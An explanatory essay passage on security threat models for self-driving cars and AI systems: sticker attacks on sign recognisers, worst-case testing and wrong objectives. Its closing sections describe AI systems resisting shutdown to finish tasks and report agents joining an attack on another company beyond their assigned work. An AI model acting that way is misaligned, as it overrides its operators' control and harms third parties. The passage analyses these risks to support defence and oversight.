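Eykholt and colleagues disguised their stickers as graffiti, which should attract less attention than a missing sign. Somebody will probably report a missing stop sign because it endangers every driver. People can still read a stop sign with stickers on it, so it could stay up for weeks while affecting only machines, and a safety driver who saw it would have no reason to take over.

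Opinions differ on whether the stickers were inconspicuous. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the changes subtle in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, while Gilmer and colleagues called them "far from subtle". Both descriptions are fair, since anyone can see the stickers but few people would suspect what they are for. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that an attack that is harder to notice may last longer and be easier to deny. But they objected to treating invisibility as a requirement, because an attacker who couldn't achieve it would do something more obvious.

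How useful stickers on a road sign are to an attacker depends on how long the attack has to last. A bag over the sign is better for causing a single crash. Someone who wanted to disrupt a company's cars for a month without getting caught might prefer stickers, if the stickers worked on those cars.

#### Worst-case tests are useful without attackers

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study adversarial examples, and only one is to defend against attackers. Another is to compare machines with people, because small changes can ruin the performance of a model that otherwise matches a human. The third is to find rare failures, because if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, bad luck probably can't either. They concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses the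 same example and argues that a car's resilience to worst-case situations can be worth studying even if nobody would try to cause a crash.

Gilmer and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend that researchers present most work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. The disagreement is therefore more about the purpose of the experiments than their value.

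The purpose affects how researchers should design the tests, though. A worst-case test covers only the changes it searches. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes to each pixel. When they changed the background freely but left the digit readable, the classifier got every picture wrong. Drawing a single random line across the picture also caused an error, usually within about six attempts. A carmaker that tested its sign recogniser only against faint noise would learn little about how it handles signs partly covered by branches, snow or graffiti.

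Models trained to resist worst-case attacks often make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Most of the group thought that any such increase should count as a loss of security, since an attacker can wait or look for a picture that the model already gets wrong. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present.

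His argument leads to a simple rule. Suppose that the protected model makes *a* more errors per hundred ordinary pictures than the unprotected one, and *b* fewer per hundred attacked pictures. It makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacked pictures *p* satisfies

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For one defence, the break-even share was 7.1 per cent, so *b* was about 13 times *a*. Attackers have surely altered far fewer than 7 per cent of road signs. By this rule a carmaker should reject that defence for sign recognition, unless an error under attack does far more harm than an ordinary one, as it might if the attacker picks a busy junction. The 7.1 per cent comes from one type of attack on one set of pictures, so it illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence about cars.

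### What the outside-attacker picture gets right

The outside-attacker picture fits the sticker and laser attacks poorly, but engineers still have good reasons to use it. One is that it leads them to ask who could have stopped the intruder. In the Jeep attack, each weakness belonged to a company that could fix it, and Sprint protected every affected car at once by blocking a port, a kind of fix that isn't available for hazards such as fog.

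Assuming an outside attacker also helps engineers make claims that they can test. Carlini and colleagues argue that any claim of robustness needs a threat model, even when the motive is not security, because otherwise no experiment could prove it wrong. "The car is safe" is too vague to refute, but a single counterexample would refute "Nobody without the manufacturer's key can install software on this chip." Researchers can make similar claims about models, such as that no sticker below a certain size will hide a stop sign, although these are much harder to establish. Carlini and colleagues also say that tests should use attacks designed for the particular defence, because standard attacks may fail against a new defence even if it is insecure.

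The outside-attacker picture fits connected machines best. A dirty sign affects only the cars that pass it, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a head unit can affect hundreds of thousands of cars in the same minute. Random failures are spread out in time and place, and a manufacturer can estimate their frequency from past driving. An attacker can make failures coincide, so the number of past accidents is a poor guide to the damage one person could do.

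### Wrong objectives

Some failures involve neither an outsider nor a false assumption about the environment. In the formula of Russell and colleagues, the assumptions *φ* hold and the machine satisfies the requirement *ψ*, but *ψ* was the wrong requirement. Their robot vacuum cleaner does what its owner asked for when it dumps dirt and collects it again. They suggest requiring a clean floor instead, but warn that nobody can prove a requirement correct, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition.

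The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian partly because it misjudged the collision and followed a rule to pull over. A stronger password or a signed update would not have prevented this. Engineers could have caught the problem by asking whether the car should ever move after a collision before somebody has checked underneath it. Looking for intruders would not have led them to that question, because it concerns what the car ought to do.

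### Systems that act against their operators

An AI system may also do things that its operators would forbid, even without malice. Russell and colleagues explain that a system that chooses the actions most likely to complete a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including being switched off or given a different task. Systems that don't resist such changes are called corrigible. The Jeep's software had no reason to resist them because it did not plan.

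The problem has now occurred in practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August report by an outside evaluator, OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

None of the four assumptions fits such a system well from its operator's point of view. The system is already inside, so it crosses any boundary on the way out. It may intend only to complete its task. It is also authorised to do much of what it does, since an agent needs access to files, tools and networks to be useful. To the company it attacks, however, it is an ordinary outside attacker, and the usual defences apply.

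The outside-attacker picture is narrower than security as its practitioners understand it, which includes insiders. American anti-hacking law covers people who exceed their authorised access, and the UN regulation on vehicle security lists employees who abuse their access as a threat. Many security methods carry over to AI systems, such as granting as few permissions as possible and keeping logs where the system cannot alter them. But engineers also have to treat the system itself as a possible threat, because a signature check that keeps strangers from installing software on a car will not stop an AI system whose operator has given it the signing key.
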